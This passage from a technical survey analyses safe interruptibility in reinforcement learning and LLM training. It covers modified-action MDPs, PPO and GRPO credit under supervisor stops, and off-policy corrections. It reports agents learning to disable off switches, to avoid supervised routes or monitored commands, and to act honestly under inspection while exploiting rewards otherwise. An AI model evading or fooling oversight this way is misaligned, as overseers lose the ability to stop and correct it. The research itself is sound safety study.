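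*Q($\lambda$) with Off-Policy Corrections* (Harutyunyan, Bellemare and colleagues, 2016) describes a continuum between one-step Q-learning and on-policy learning. Its method keeps the long returns and corrects each reward with the current table. The paper proves that the method finds the optimal values for any behaviour policy if λ is below (1 − γ)/2γ. At the discount factor that Leike and colleagues used, 0.99, the limit is about 0.005, which is almost one-step learning. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the paper's experiments suggest that larger values work when the two policies are close. How far an off-policy learner can safely look ahead still depends on how far the executed actions depart from its own policy.

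### The policy as specified and the policy as executed

Everitt, who had worked on the gridworlds, returned to the question with Langlois in 2021. Langlois and Everitt start from the usual formal model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. It assumes that the agent's chosen action is the one that happens. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* drops this assumption and adds a function

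$$\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which gives the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call π the *virtual policy* and the resulting behaviour the *empirical policy*. In plainer terms, one is the policy as specified and the other is the policy as executed.

The 2016 interruption scheme is the special case in which the function mixes π with a replacement policy. The new model also covers worn-out motors, a policy that loses precision when engineers compress it, and a rule that blocks certain actions. Because the function takes the whole policy as input, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network and lets it proceed only if satisfied.

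An agent can escape such modifications in two ways. It can steer towards states where they matter less, for example by disabling an off switch in advance. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to learn this an *adversarial state incentive*. It can also change its policy so that the modification doesn't trigger, for example by looking harmless to an inspector. They call a tendency to learn this an *adversarial policy incentive*.

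### Four objectives

Without modifications, the standard ways of stating what a reinforcement learning algorithm should find all lead to an optimal policy. With them, the answers come apart. Three of the four objectives that Langlois and Everitt study use a table of action values, and their updates differ only in the target:

$$\text{Bellman optimality:}\quad r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

$$\text{Virtual policy value:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \quad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

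$$\text{Empirical policy value:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \quad a' \sim \mathcal{P}_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s')$$

Q-learning's objective is *Bellman optimality*. The target does not include the function P_A, so the solution is the optimal policy for a world without modifications. The one-line proof extends the 2016 result for Q-learning from interruptions to any kind of modification, as long as the agent still experiences every action in every state.

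The objective of Virtual Sarsa is the *virtual policy value*, which again does not include P_A. Virtual Sarsa has the same update as Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa and converges to the same values as Q-learning.

*Empirical policy value* is the objective of Empirical Sarsa, which uses the next action that actually took place. Its values include the effect of every later modification, but the algorithm picks the action with the highest value as if that choice could not be modified. It has an adversarial state incentive but no adversarial policy incentive.

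This objective may also have no solution. Langlois and Everitt give an example with one decision, where action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again, with a discount factor of 0.9. A supervisor substitutes action 2 if and only if the policy is certain to choose action 3. While the policy favours action 1, action 3 has the higher value, at 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Once the policy settles on action 3, the value of action 3 drops to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so no policy is consistent with its own action values.

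*Reward maximization* simply asks for the policy with the highest expected return. Evolution strategies, which search for good parameters by trial and error, have this objective. In the basic form, the algorithm makes N copies of the policy's parameters w, adds random noise ε_n to each copy, runs each one to get a total reward R_n, and moves the parameters towards the noise that scored well:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} R_n\, \varepsilon_n$$

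The update links a policy only to its score, without using states, actions or next steps. Anything that affects the score, including every modification, therefore affects what the algorithm learns, and both adversarial incentives are present.

### Supervision by simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested all four on a task designed to distinguish them. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In the simulation, honest work earns 0 and the exploit earns 1. In reality, they earn 2 and 3. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, with a penalty of 3.

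They trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps, and all 100 runs of an algorithm ended with the same policy. The average returns in the last column follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | exploits | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | exploits | 0.6 |
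| Evolution strategies | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |
| *Honest policy, for comparison* | reality | completes | completes | 1.8 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa started with the honest policy because of how the code broke ties, but training left them with a much worse return. They kept choosing reality and trying the exploit, and the supervisor kept stopping them. The penalty for the abort was assigned to the table entry for aborting, so the entry for the exploit kept its value of 3.

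Empirical Sarsa estimated the value of choosing reality from what happened there, which was usually an abort. It therefore moved to the simulation, where nobody intervenes. It did not learn that behaving well in the simulation would let it work in reality, since that requires linking an action in one state to the supervisor's response in another.

Evolution strategies did find that link, though they needed orders of magnitude more training data. The resulting policy behaves honestly in the simulation, where the supervisor looks, and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for when an AI system cooperates until it is in a position not to. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low returns, because the supervisor can see from their failed attempts that the reward is flawed.

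### Is Virtual Sarsa really on-policy?

Langlois and Everitt conclude that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not predict how it adapts. Its adaptation depends on the objective it satisfies in the limit. Virtual Sarsa, which they class as on-policy, learns the same policy as off-policy Q-learning, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies, also on-policy, each learn a different one.

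It is debatable whether Virtual Sarsa is on-policy. Without modifications it is the same as ordinary Sarsa, so it is on-policy. Once a supervisor replaces some of its actions, the samples come from the policy as executed but the update estimates the value of the policy as specified, which is off-policy learning by the usual definition. Langlois and Everitt call it on-policy because the update still samples the next action from the agent's current policy instead of taking the maximum over the action values in the table. A defender of the 2017 claim could answer that interruptions make Virtual Sarsa off-policy, and that this is why it ignores them.

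That reply saves the claim but removes most of its content. Deciding whether an algorithm counts as off-policy under interruption requires checking which next action its update uses, and that already tells us how it will respond, so the label adds nothing. The label also gives the wrong prediction in cases where nobody disputes that it applies. Two-step Q-learning is off-policy, and it learns to avoid the interrupted state. The Q-learning agent that Riedl and Harrison trained learned to disable its button, because the remote control worked as part of the environment. The label also puts Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies in the same class, although one moved away from supervision and the other learned to pass inspection.

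*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, summarizes the result by the causal effects each algorithm ignores, without using the terms on-policy or off-policy. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignore the effect of the modification on the action taken. Empirical Sarsa ignores it only for the current action, so it tries to disable the off switch.

### Leaving the switch alone and drinking the whisky

Langlois and Everitt also trained the four algorithms on modified versions of the two gridworlds. They shrank the whisky grid to four squares by two and biased the drunken steps away from the gold, because a random walk does little harm in such a small space.

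| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

Virtual Sarsa's off-switch result is the least reliable of these because individual runs fluctuated between strategies during training. Langlois and Everitt attribute the fluctuation to a fixed learning rate.

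No algorithm passes both tests, because a supervisor's interruption and the whisky both override the agent's choice of action. An algorithm either takes such overrides into account or it does not, and nothing in the data distinguishes legitimate control from damage. Q-learning does not take them into account, which stops it from resisting its supervisor but also from avoiding harm to itself.

The designer can supply the missing distinction by choosing which action to record. Suppose the drunken agent tries to go right and stumbles left. If the learner records "left", the stumble counts as a modified action and Q-learning ignores it. If the learner records "right", the stumble counts as part of the environment, in which walking right no longer works well after whisky, and Q-learning will avoid the flask. Recording the executed action for interruptions and the intended action for accidents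 would give the right behaviour in both grids, but someone has to sort the two kinds of event in advance. The method also works only if the modification depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it would not help with a supervisor who tests the policy elsewhere, as in the simulation task.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) instead changes the reward. It uses a grid much like the off-switch environment and lets the agent refuse a shutdown request without penalty. Standard training still produced agents that avoid shutdown. If refusals are banned, the agent benefits from taking the detour to the button, and if acceptance is rewarded, it goes out of its way to trigger requests.

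Hudson's solution rewards each action with the value it would have if the agent refused all shutdown requests, plus a small bonus for accepting them. With the returns from the original grid, the direct route is worth 42, or slightly more if the agent accepts shutdown, and the detour is worth 38, so the agent walks straight to the goal and accepts any request. The agent must care only about the immediate reward, or it would again have a reason to protect its future reward. Like Q-learning's target, this reward uses the value of a world in which nobody interrupts the agent. But here the designers include that value deliberately, and the method still works if the agent knows that it can be shut down, a case that Hudson says the 2016 approach excludes.

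### How far the scheme reaches

The four objectives describe what an algorithm converges to after unlimited training, but a finite run that starts from a capable model may end up elsewhere. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) applied evolution strategies to whole language models with billions of parameters, using only 30 noisy copies per update. One experiment rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model solely for short answers. GRPO with little or no penalty for drifting from the original model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies reached a similar reward without that penalty and never produced such strings.

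Evolution strategies did not exploit the flaw most, although they are the purest reward maximizers in Langlois and Everitt's scheme. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because the method rewards a whole neighbourhood of similar models, and a model that cheats usually has neighbours that score badly. The experiment involved no interruption, so it doesn't contradict the convergence results, but it shows that an algorithm's objective is a poor guide to which exploits the algorithm will find in a limited search.

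A language model can also do well on these grids for reasons unrelated to any learning rule. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text and gave them to four language models that had not been trained on the task or told the goal. One of them, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored about 41 on the off-switch performance function and 44 on the whisky task, close to the best safe scores on both. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked into the tile and, when interrupted, concluded that it had picked the object up. A good score on the off-switch test therefore does not show that an agent is indifferent to being stopped.

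Policy-gradient methods are the main gap in the scheme. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE in one extra experiment, a single choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The more probable the policy makes an action, the less often the environment carries it out. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa settled on the highest-reward action and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies put most of their probability on the lowest-reward action, which made it rare, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its probability almost equally between the two better actions and averaged −0.54, the lowest result of all. Langlois and Everitt state that REINFORCE can be shown to behave differently from the other algorithms, but leave an exact account to future work. PPO and GRPO descend from REINFORCE, so what they learn under interruption has to be derived separately.

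## What do PPO and GRPO learn when the agent is interrupted?

Suppose an agent starts each run by choosing between two routes. The direct route passes a checkpoint and gives a reward of 1 if the agent arrives. At the checkpoint, the agent's own policy is always to continue, but a supervisor stops it half the time, and a stopped run gets a reward of 0. The detour avoids the checkpoint and always gives a reward of 0.9. For a language model, the direct route could be a command that a monitor sometimes blocks, and the detour could be a clumsier command that the monitor doesn't check.

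Without the supervisor, the direct route would be better (1 versus 0.9). A safely interruptible algorithm must therefore learn to take the direct route, even though the supervisor is present in every run it learns from.

Let p be the probability of choosing the direct route, and let one parameter z control it through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gradient of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p for the direct choice and −p for the detour. If the learner credits the two choices with $G_{\text{direct}}$ and $G_{\text{detour}}$ on average, the average policy-gradient update to z is

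$$p\,(1-p)\,G_{\text{direct}} - (1-p)\,p\,G_{\text{detour}} = p\,(1-p)\,\big(G_{\text{direct}} - G_{\text{detour}}\big)$$

A baseline lowers the credit for both routes by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which one the agent learns to take. Without the baseline, the detour's credit is always 0.9. The agent therefore learns to take the direct route if that route's average credit is above 0.9, and the detour if it is below. The direct route's average credit depends on how the learner treats the stopped runs.

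### Ordinary returns

With ordinary returns, half the direct runs receive a credit of 1 and half receive 0, for an average of 0.5, so the agent learns the detour.

GRPO reaches this result by comparing rollouts. Suppose a group of four contains two detours and two direct runs, one of which the supervisor stopped. The detours earn a reward of 0.9 each, the successful direct run earns 1 and the stopped one earns 0, so the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.41. The detours get advantages of +0.49 each, the successful direct run gets +0.74 and the stopped one gets −1.72. The advantages of the two direct runs sum to −0.98, so the update makes the direct route less likely.

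PPO's value function doesn't help in its usual form, because it learns to predict the return that runs actually get from the checkpoint, which is 0.5 on average. The direct choice gets 0.5 whether PPO uses the full return or bootstraps from that prediction. The A2C agent in the gridworlds also had a value function, and it pressed the button that disabled its off switch, as expected from this calculation.

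El Mhamdi and colleagues call a learning rule *neutral* if the probability of interruption doesn't affect the rule itself or, given the state, the action and the current Q-table, the data used in an update. One-step Q-learning is neutral, but learning from full returns is not, because the supervisor determines how often the direct route returns 1 rather than 0.

### When GRPO counts wins

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can change the outcome if the rollouts in a group share the supervisor's decision. Suppose the decision depends on the prompt, so that the supervisor stops either all the direct runs in a group or none of them. Each group then contains only two different rewards. If two rollouts take each route, the direct ones get an advantage of +1 when they go through and −1 when they are stopped, although their reward is only 0.1 higher than the detour's in the first case and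 0.9 lower in the second.

GRPO then learns whichever route wins in more groups. If the supervisor stops the direct runs in 40% of groups, the direct route is worth only 0.6 on average, but the agent learns it because it wins in the other 60%. The agent still learns the detour once the supervisor stops them in more than half of the groups, so this is not a safeguard. For the same reason, GRPO would favour any gamble that usually wins a little and occasionally loses a lot.

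The same distortion appears in forecasting. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained language models to predict the probability of random yes-or-no outcomes. Models trained with GRPO became highly overconfident, while those trained with PPO or RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others, were well calibrated. The paper traced the difference to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents with GRPO, therefore subtracts the group mean but omits the division. Dr. GRPO does the same, though *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes it as a repair for a different bias, the extra weight that the division gives to very easy and very hard prompts.

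If the supervisor decides separately for each rollout and the group is large, the standard deviation is about the same in every group. Dividing by it then only rescales the update, and the agent learns the detour.

### Masking the supervisor's step

An obvious remedy is to exclude the step that the supervisor controlled from the loss. This is correct as far as it goes. Suppose the supervisor takes over at some state with probability θ. The executed action then comes from the agent with probability $(1-\theta)\,\pi(a \mid s)$ and from the supervisor with probability $\theta\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid s)$. Neither θ nor the replacement policy depends on the model's parameters, so the gradient of the log-probability is

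$$\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\ \text{if the agent acted}, \qquad 0\ \text{if the supervisor acted}$$

Masking removes the supervisor's step from the loss, just as it removes a tool's response. But it does not affect the choice of route, which the agent made before the supervisor acted. That choice still gets a return of 0 when the supervisor stops the run, so its average credit remains 0.5 and the agent learns the detour. The derivation shows that a masked policy gradient is the exact gradient of the reward the agent collects under supervision. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, its objective is reward maximization, so the agent adapts to interruptions.

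The derivation assumes that the supervisor's decision depends only on the state. If the supervisor reacts to the policy itself, the update leaves out the policy's effect on the supervisor's decision. In the simulation task from the previous section, a supervisor checks whether the agent would cheat in simulation before letting it work in reality. A policy gradient agent with a separate table entry for each state would first learn to cheat in simulation, since cheating earns 1 there and honesty earns 0. The supervisor would then force the agent to abort every attempt to work in reality, so the agent would move to the simulation, as Empirical Sarsa did.

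That result may not hold for a neural network, which shares its parameters across situations. An update that reinforces cheating in reality can also change what the network does in simulation, and vice versa.

### Weighting only the current token

PPO's importance ratio corrects for changes in the agent's own policy, not for the supervisor's interruptions. It compares an action's probability under the policy being trained with its probability under the earlier version that produced the data. At the checkpoint, both versions go on, so the ratio is 1. The supervisor's 50% chance of stopping the run appears in neither probability.

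Putting the supervisor into the denominator is not enough either, because it corrects only the checkpoint step. At the checkpoint, the executed policy continues half the time and stops half the time, while the agent's own policy always continues, so the correct weights are 1/0.5 = 2 for continuing and 0/0.5 = 0 for stopping. But PPO multiplies each token's ratio by that token's own advantage, so the earlier choice of route keeps its own ratio and its average credit of 0.5.

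*COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap for language models trained on outdated samples. A token can have the right weight while its advantage still depends on what an older version of the model wrote after it. The paper calls this *advantage staleness* and shows that without a separate correction, the value estimates remain those of the older model. A supervisor's intervention has the same effect, except that fresher samples don't remove it.

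### Weighting the whole future

The credit for the direct route changes if the learner weights each return by everything that happened after the choice. If π is the agent's own policy and μ the policy as executed, supervisor included, the weight for a choice at step t is

$$w_t = \prod_{k>t} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\mu(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

In classical off-policy learning, a direct run that gets through has a weight of 2 and a stopped one has a weight of 0. The average credit is 0.5 × 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 × 0 = 1, so the agent learns the direct route.

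The method requires the true probability of a stop. If the engineers assume 40% when it is actually 50%, each uninterrupted run gets a weight of 1/0.6 = 1.67. The average credit is then 0.83, which is too low, and the agent takes the detour. When a person at a control panel decides whether to stop a run, the probability isn't known, so someone would have to estimate it. If the supervisor stops every run, there are no uninterrupted runs to reweight.

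The variance of the weights is also a problem. If the direct route has ten checkpoints and the supervisor stops the agent at each with probability one half, only one run in 1,024 gets through on average, and it receives a weight of 1,024. About 94% of batches of 64 direct runs contain no run that gets through.

Armstrong gives two examples in which this weighting works badly. In one, the agent can collect a reward and return to the start any number of times. The supervisor leaves the agent alone in a round with probability q, and a round leads back to the start with probability p. If q is no larger than p, the variance of the weighted reward is infinite.

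The other example has a true value of −2. The agent chooses with equal probability between an action with reward −1 and one with reward −3, and interruptions force the −3 action with a probability that rises as 1 − 1/(n log n) in episode n. The −1 action still occurs infinitely often, but if it occurs in episode 1,000, it has a weight of about 6,900, which lowers the average over all episodes so far to −7 or below. Armstrong proves that the estimates converge if the probability of interruption rises more slowly, as 1 − 1/log n, or stays below some fixed limit under 1.

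### Clipping the weights

Clipping the weights would limit the variance, but a low cap would bring back the avoidance that the weights were supposed to remove. With a cap c of at most 2, a direct run that gets through has a weight of c instead of 2. The average credit is then 0.5c, so the agent learns the direct route only if c is above 1.8. With PPO's typical upper limit of 1.2, the credit is 0.6 and the agent learns the detour.

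More frequent interruptions require a higher cap, so a given cap distorts the result more as people intervene more often. If the supervisor stops nine runs in ten, the correct weight is 10 and the cap has to be above 9. The next section covers the settings that language model training systems use. Designers choose those settings for differences between versions of a model, which are usually much smaller than the effect of an override.

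Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs avoids this problem in the example. The direct runs that get through all have the same weight and the stopped ones have zero weight, so the average is 1 whatever the cap. But the weights then only remove the stopped runs, which a learner can do without knowing any probabilities.

### Discarding interrupted rollouts

If the learner discards every stopped run, the remaining direct runs all have a reward of 1, so the direct route looks better than the detour. To discard these runs, the learner needs only a record of which runs the supervisor stopped, not an estimate of θ.

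With a policy gradient, the result also depends on when the learner computes the baseline. In REINFORCE with no baseline, a stopped run contributes nothing to the update because its return is 0, so deleting it changes nothing and the agent still learns the detour. If the learner deletes the stopped runs and then computes the baseline from the rest, the baseline lies between 0.9 and 1. The direct runs have returns above the baseline and the detours have returns below it, so the agent learns the direct route.

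If the learner computes the baseline from all runs and deletes the stopped ones afterwards, the outcome is a mixture. The baseline is 0.9 − 0.4p, and the average update to z is proportional to

$$0.5\,\big(1 - (0.9 - 0.4p)\big) - \big(0.9 - (0.9 - 0.4p)\big) = 0.05 - 0.2p$$

This is positive when p is below 0.25 and negative when p is above it, so the agent ends up taking the direct route a quarter of the time. In GRPO, the order of two lines of code could therefore determine whether the policy ignores the supervisor or mostly avoids the supervisor.

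Discarding interrupted runs can teach the agent the worse route if the supervisor is competent. Suppose half of the direct runs would fail and earn 0 if left alone, and the supervisor stops exactly those runs. The direct route is then worth 0.5, with or without the supervisor, and the detour is better. But the learner sees only the successful direct runs, so the direct route still looks worth 1 and the agent learns to take it. Ordinary returns give the right answer here. Weighting the whole future also works if the weights use each run's own probability of being stopped, since the successful runs then have a weight of 1 and the credit is 0.5. If the weights use only the overall rate of 50%, the successful runs get a weight of 2 and the direct route looks worth 1 again, as with discarding.

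A good supervisor is more likely to stop runs that are going badly, so this case is probably closer to practice than random stops. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example in which the same error causes the agent to be interrupted more often. With a discount factor γ, action a is worth γ/3 and action b is worth γ/2. Deleting the interrupted episodes raises the estimate for a to 2γ/3, so the agent switches to a, which leads towards the state where the interruptions happen.

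El Mhamdi and colleagues discard single interrupted steps. Their agents learn from one step at a time and bootstrap from a table, so removing an interrupted step also removes its effect on what they learn about earlier choices. In a policy gradient with full returns, removing the step only masks it, and the returns used to train earlier choices still include the interruption.

### Bootstrapping from the interrupted state

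PPO's value function offers a way to keep the stopped runs without counting the stop as a result. When the supervisor intervenes, the learner ends the run at the checkpoint and fills in the missing future with the value function's estimate V for that state. Half the runs go on and earn 1, and the other half contribute V, so the estimate has to satisfy

$$V = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times V$$

The solution is V = 1, so the direct choice gets a credit of 1 and the agent learns the direct route. Repeated updates from zero give 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375, approaching 1. Safe Sarsa makes the same kind of substitution with its table.

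Reinforcement learning already uses this method for time limits. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that if a task could in principle continue when training cuts an episode off, the learner should bootstrap from the last state, and that treating the time limit as a real ending is a common mistake. *rl-triton* (2026), a software library for these calculations, separates the two cases. After a *termination*, the value of the future is zero, and after a *truncation*, the user supplies a continuation value. The learner cannot read that value from the next position in its data, because that position belongs to the next episode.

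PPO can therefore ignore a supervisor if the engineers label a stop as a truncation. If they label it as a termination, the stopped run counts as a failure and the direct route is worth 0.5 again. The formulas in *COPC* set the value after the last token to zero, so they treat the end of every rollout as a termination.

The value function must also learn from the bootstrapped targets. If engineers bootstrap only when computing advantages and train the value function on ordinary returns, it will predict 0.5 at the checkpoint. The direct choice then gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the agent still learns the detour.

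Bootstrapping has two further limits in this example. If the supervisor stops every run, the equation becomes V = V, which any number satisfies, so the estimate depends on the starting value and on what the network has learned from other states. If the supervisor stops only the runs that would fail, and the value function can't distinguish those from the others, the equation is the same as before, so bootstrapping, like discarding, gives an estimate of 1 although the direct route is worth 0.5.

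GRPO has no value function, so it could estimate the reward the agent would have earned without the interruption only by restoring the state at the checkpoint and sampling a continuation without the supervisor. This is feasible in a sandbox but not after an intervention in the real world.

Hu and colleagues combine weights with bootstrapping. They multiply each later prediction error $\delta_j$, the difference between the value predicted at a step and the estimate available one step later, by a clipped ratio. Their ratio compares two versions of the model, but the formula also works with the supervisor in the denominator. If the weight for a stop stays at 0 and only the weight for going on is capped at 1.2, the estimate at the checkpoint solves 0.5 × 1.2 × (1 − V) = 0. This gives V = 1, so the cap does not change the estimate.

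But Hu and colleagues clip the ratio on both sides. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a stop has a weight of 0.8 instead of 0, and the equation becomes

$$0.5 \times 1.2 \times (1 - V) + 0.5 \times 0.8 \times (0 - V) = 0$$

The solution is 0.6. They prove that, in general, the value function converges to the value of a compromise policy that takes each action in proportion to its executed probability times its clipped ratio. At the checkpoint, this policy continues 60% of the time. The agent would learn the direct route only if the upper clipping limit were more than nine times the lower one.

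Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. In this example, the methods are safely interruptible if they use a value function and the stops are random, or if they are given the true probability of a stop and don't clip the weights. All the runs are freshly sampled, so the age of the data doesn't affect the result.

### What happened in experiments

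Most of these cases remain untested, but Conrad and colleagues did use masking in a study of drones that briefly lose control to a supervisor. They used PPO to train the drones to cross a 20-metre square among up to ten moving obstacles. The share of episodes with an override rose from zero to one half over the first two million of five million training steps. Each override lasted 5 to 20 steps, or 0.5 to 2 seconds. One of the four supervisors used in training steered away from the goal and towards the nearest obstacle.

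During an override, the drone's network kept proposing actions that the simulator did not carry out. Conrad and colleagues set the advantage of those steps to zero after computing the advantages for the whole rollout, so training neither reinforced nor discouraged those actions. They did not mask the value function, so it learned the value of flying with occasional overrides.

According to the derivation, this design does not remove an override's effect on earlier choices. With the study's settings, a prediction error keeps about 94% of its weight with each step back, so an error during an override still has 54% of its weight ten steps earlier. If overrides had reduced the drone's reward and it could have avoided them through its choice of route, it should have learned to avoid them.

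Overrides began at a random time between step 20 and step 200, whatever the drone was doing, and the drone could escape one only by reaching the goal early. Masked PPO therefore had almost no opportunity to learn to avoid a supervisor during training, so the study can't show whether it would.

Conrad and colleagues tested what an agent gains from taking overrides into account by flying each test twice under identical conditions, once with an override and once without. Only the interrupted drone collided after regaining control in 15% of cases with the standard network, compared with 4% to 6% for three networks that received a signal whenever a supervisor had replaced their action. The share of flights that failed only because of the override fell from 23% to between 7% and 14%. When a human operator took over once per flight, with 40 flights per network, that share fell from about 65% to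 between 21% and 25%. A safely interruptible agent would ignore overrides when learning, but a drone that has to fly safely after a pilot hands back control needs to learn how they affect it.

Conrad and colleagues also tested a supervisor that took over when a drone came within two metres of an obstacle. A drone could avoid these takeovers by keeping its distance from obstacles, which is what its designers would want. But the researchers used this supervisor only after training, so the drones could not learn from it.

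Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, make avoiding interventions the agent's goal. They assume that nobody can write down the true reward and that a supervisor can only press an emergency stop. Each step gets a reward of −1 if it triggers a stop and 0 otherwise. In the route example, the direct route would then be worth −0.5 and the detour 0, so the agent would learn to take the detour. An earlier method, RLIF, trains on this signal alone.

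For example, in a simulated lunar lander task, the supervisor stops the lander if it descends too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. RIFT, from Pronovost and colleagues, adds a penalty for departing from a prior policy that already has some useful knowledge of the task. It learned to land without triggering the stop. The penalty only helps to choose among the many policies that avoid being stopped, and doesn't make the agent indifferent to the supervisor.

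Training the agent only to avoid intervention worked well when the supervisor stopped it for small mistakes, because few wrong policies could then escape intervention. The prior mattered more when the supervisor rarely intervened. As a check, Pronovost and colleagues built a prior from the stop signals alone. It succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly improved on it because the prior contained no information beyond those signals. All the supervisors in these experiments were simulated.

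The algorithm in this study is a form of Q-learning that reuses old data, so it is off-policy. It still learned to avoid the supervisor because the stop changed its reward instead of only replacing an action.

An agent can also learn to fool a supervisor instead of avoiding it. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a learned filter blocked dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter.

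In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) change the reward for the opposite purpose. They propose training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would not prefer a longer run to one that a shutdown cuts short, so it would have no reason to take a detour to keep running. This approach doesn't depend on the learner misjudging how often a supervisor will intervene.

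The table shows each method's result in the route example. The direct route is the right choice when stops are random. In the last column, the detour is right because the supervisor stops exactly the direct runs that would have failed, which are half of them.

| How the learner treats a stop | Average credit for the direct route (random stops) | What the agent learns (random stops) | What the agent learns (stops only failing runs) |
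|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary returns | 0.5 | detour | detour |
| Mask the supervisor's step | 0.5 | detour | detour |
| Weight each token by its own ratio | 0.5 | detour | detour |
| Weight the whole future by the true probability of a stop | 1 | direct route | detour if it knows the probability for each run, direct route if it knows only the average |
| Same, with weights capped at 1.2 | 0.6 | detour | detour |
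| Discard stopped runs, then compute the baseline | 1 | direct route | direct route |
| Compute the baseline, then discard stopped runs | depends on the baseline | direct route a quarter of the time | direct route a quarter of the time |
| Bootstrap at the checkpoint, for both the value function and the advantages (PPO only) | 1 | direct route | direct route |
| Bootstrap for the advantages only (PPO only) | 0.75 | detour | detour |
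| Reward of −1 for a stop and no other reward | −0.5, against 0 for the detour | detour | detour |

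## How off-policy is language-model training, and what do its corrections correct?

The calculations for the interrupted agent assumed that the current model had produced every run, which is rarely true in language-model training. DeepSeek, for example, uses asynchronous generation for nearly all of its reinforcement learning, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). One version of the model may therefore write the start of a rollout and a later version the end, and the model being trained may have changed again before it learns from the result.

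### Where the mismatch comes from

The simplest cause of off-policy training is reuse. PPO makes several updates on each batch, and after the first, the samples come from an older model. Splitting a batch and making an update on each part has the same effect. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 1,024 rollouts per step. Some runs made one update with all 1,024, which counts as on-policy, and others made four updates with 256 each. Both kinds of run collapsed. After a period of steady learning, the gradients suddenly became very large and the model stopped working.

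Since even the on-policy runs failed, Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the software. Labs generate rollouts with an inference engine, a program built for speed, and compute gradients with a separate training program. Even with identical weights, the two programs give slightly different probabilities because their numerical precision and low-level code differ.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain why small differences matter. Subtracting a baseline is harmless on-policy because the gradient of the log-probability, written s, averages to zero over the model's own samples. Over samples from another distribution q, it does not. If a is the expected advantage after each possible next token, the average update at a given point in the text has two parts:

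$$\mathbb{E}_q[a\,s] = \mathbb{E}_q[a]\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] + \mathrm{Cov}_q(a, s)$$

The covariance raises the probability of tokens that do better than the alternatives. The other part, the *drift*, pulls the learner towards the sampler where the expected advantage is positive and pushes it away where it is negative, regardless of which token did better.

Asynchronous generation adds a lag. Rollouts vary in length, and in the workloads that *DORA* (2026) examined, the 99th-percentile answer was more than ten times as long as the median. In *Seer* (2025), waiting for stragglers took up nearly half of the generation time. An asynchronous system trains on the rollouts that have finished while the others continue, and each update adds one to the staleness of the unfinished rollouts. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) separates the updates that happen while the model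 is still writing from those that happen while a finished rollout waits in a queue.

Other methods use old samples on purpose. If every rollout in a GRPO group fails, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. ARPO therefore mixes replayed rollouts with fresh ones, and RePO picks past rollouts by recency and reward. Training data can also include expert demonstrations. If a person wrote them, there is no recorded behaviour-policy probability to use as the denominator of an importance weight.

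### What staleness costs

Asynchronous training saves a lot of time. Li and colleagues measured 26 seconds per update on six GPUs, compared with 97 seconds when the learner waited for every rollout. Hu and colleagues report steps 1.7 times as fast as with synchronous PPO, and *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2.46-fold speedup.

The loss in accuracy can be large. The runs in the table used no special correction, only a plain policy gradient for the puzzles and GRPO's ordinary clipping for the mathematics.

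| Study | Task and model | Mismatch | Accuracy | With fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
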